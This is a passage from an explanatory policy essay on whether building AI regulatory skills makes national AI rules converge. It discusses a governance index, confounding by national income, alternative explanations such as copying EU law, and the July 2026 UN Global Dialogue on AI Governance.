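Testing expertise does not predict scores well either. Singapore's institute led or helped lead all three of the International Network's published joint exercises, yet the country scored 45, slightly below Nigeria's 46. The index focuses on human rights, including worker protection and gender equality, so an excellent testing institute adds little to a country's score.

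European Union membership seems to matter more. Eleven of the 15 highest-ranked countries are EU members, including Latvia, Slovenia and Bulgaria. These countries' regulators differ in skill, but the EU's AI Act applies in all of them. The Act is the clearest case of identical national rules, and it came from a common legislature.

The index does not measure whether countries' rules are compatible. Two countries could both score 60 even if no single product could meet both sets of rules. The index is also unsuitable for a simple test of whether skills lead to better rules. Its score includes policies on skills, so those policies would count on both sides of the comparison and automatically produce a correlation.

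In the 39 African countries surveyed, governments had put 66% of policies on labour and skills into practice but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. This shows that skills programmes can move ahead before other AI policies are carried out. It doesn't show that the spending on skills was wasted, because training may take years to affect regulation.

### Why a correlation would not be enough

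Even a perfect measure of regulators' skills would not separate the effect of skills from that of income, because rich countries can afford both trained regulators and well-funded enforcement. Suppose that 80% of 50 rich countries and 20% of 50 poorer ones have strong AI rules, whether or not their regulators are skilled. Countries with skilled regulators would still have strong rules more often, because more of them are rich.

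| | Rich countries with strong rules | Poorer countries with strong rules | All countries with strong rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled regulators | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Unskilled regulators | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |

In this example, countries with skilled regulators appear more than twice as likely to have strong rules, even though skills make no difference. The same would happen if compute replaced skills in the comparison, or if compatible rules replaced strong ones. Comparing countries with similar incomes would remove this error, but other sources of error would remain. For instance, a government that cares about AI might both train its regulators and pass new laws.

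The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a network of policymakers from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India who work together on AI governance. Ghana and Kenya are among only six African countries that score above the index's global average. The network may have helped them, but governments already active on AI were probably more likely to join, which makes its effect hard to judge.

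### Other reasons for rules to converge

Countries may also adopt similar rules because they copy the EU, want access to a large market or belong to the same regional body. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about where similar rules should appear first.

| Explanation | Where similar rules should appear first |
|---|---|
| Shared skills | Where regulators have had training, whatever their trade or region |
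| Copying EU law | Where governments have few specialists to draft their own, or close legal ties to Europe |
| Trade pressure | In countries and industries that sell a lot to the same foreign market |
| Regional bodies | Among members of the same organisation |

Data protection offers some evidence that copying and trade help national rules work together. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate. It has approved South Korea on this basis, and Chin and colleagues report that South Korea, Singapore and the UK have all adopted similar mechanisms. All three have capable regulators, but businesses also had an obvious reason to want the data to flow. The UK also watches EU rules on AI and product liability to keep its products compatible with the European market.

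The pressure may be stronger for poorer countries. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) describes a "regulatory spillover" that pushes developing countries to adapt their institutions to rules made elsewhere. If this is right, a lack of skills could even speed up convergence, because a ministry without AI specialists may find it easiest to copy a foreign law. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) finds that national AI strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. This could be because these countries are copying others, or because newly trained officials are writing their first strategies.

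A law copied from another country can be compatible with the original and still fail in practice. If Uganda adopted the EU's testing requirements but had nobody to check the reports, a developer could submit results from a test run only in English and expect approval. Training people to check the reports would then improve safety without making the laws more alike.

Regional bodies can make rules work together without making them identical. ASEAN has model contract terms that companies can use when sending personal data between countries with different laws. The African Union's AI strategy and ASEAN's guide to AI governance, both from 2024, are voluntary for their members. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge says regional forums reach equivalent safety and accountability by different means, such as supervised trials of new products in the Asia-Pacific and required safeguards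 for algorithms in Southeast Asia. Equivalent results would be better than identical laws, but proving equivalence would require shared tests, which hardly exist yet.

Skilled regulators may also choose different rules. In the chatbot example, a Ugandan official who understands the shared test might notice that it has no requests about a fraud common in Kampala and refuse to rely on it, whereas an untrained official would have accepted it. The developer would then face an extra test, but Ugandans would be safer. In practice, the expert governments of the United States and the EU have set different thresholds for large models.

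### The UN dialogue of July 2026

Governments discussed many of these questions at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations. The United Nations (2026) describes the event as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. Its outcome was a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia.

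UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" on two relevant points about capacity building. Countries need to build capacity, "not access alone", and gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. The summary also notes calls for more investment in all of these. The UN advisory body took a similar position in 2024, saying that compute has no value without talent and data. The summary shows wide support for training, but agreement that countries need skills is not evidence that skills will make their rules work together.

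In the automatic transcript of the United Nations session *Bridging AI divides* (2026), a UNDP official said that AI was already entering countries through public purchasing and outside suppliers, faster than institutions could keep up. An official from the UN's disaster-risk office wanted countries to be able to evaluate and govern AI as well as use it. A purchasing officer who could understand a test report would help with both concerns, even in a country with no AI law.

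At the same session, the head of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, said it had provided training programmes and tools for more than 50,000 civil servants and court officials in 192 countries. UNESCO also promotes its own recommendation on AI ethics, which its member states adopted in 2021, and helps governments assess how ready they are to apply it. If countries with UNESCO-trained officials later pass similar laws, the cause could be the officials' new skills or the recommendation they all studied. A course that taught regulators how to check a safety test, without recommending any particular law, would help separate the two causes.
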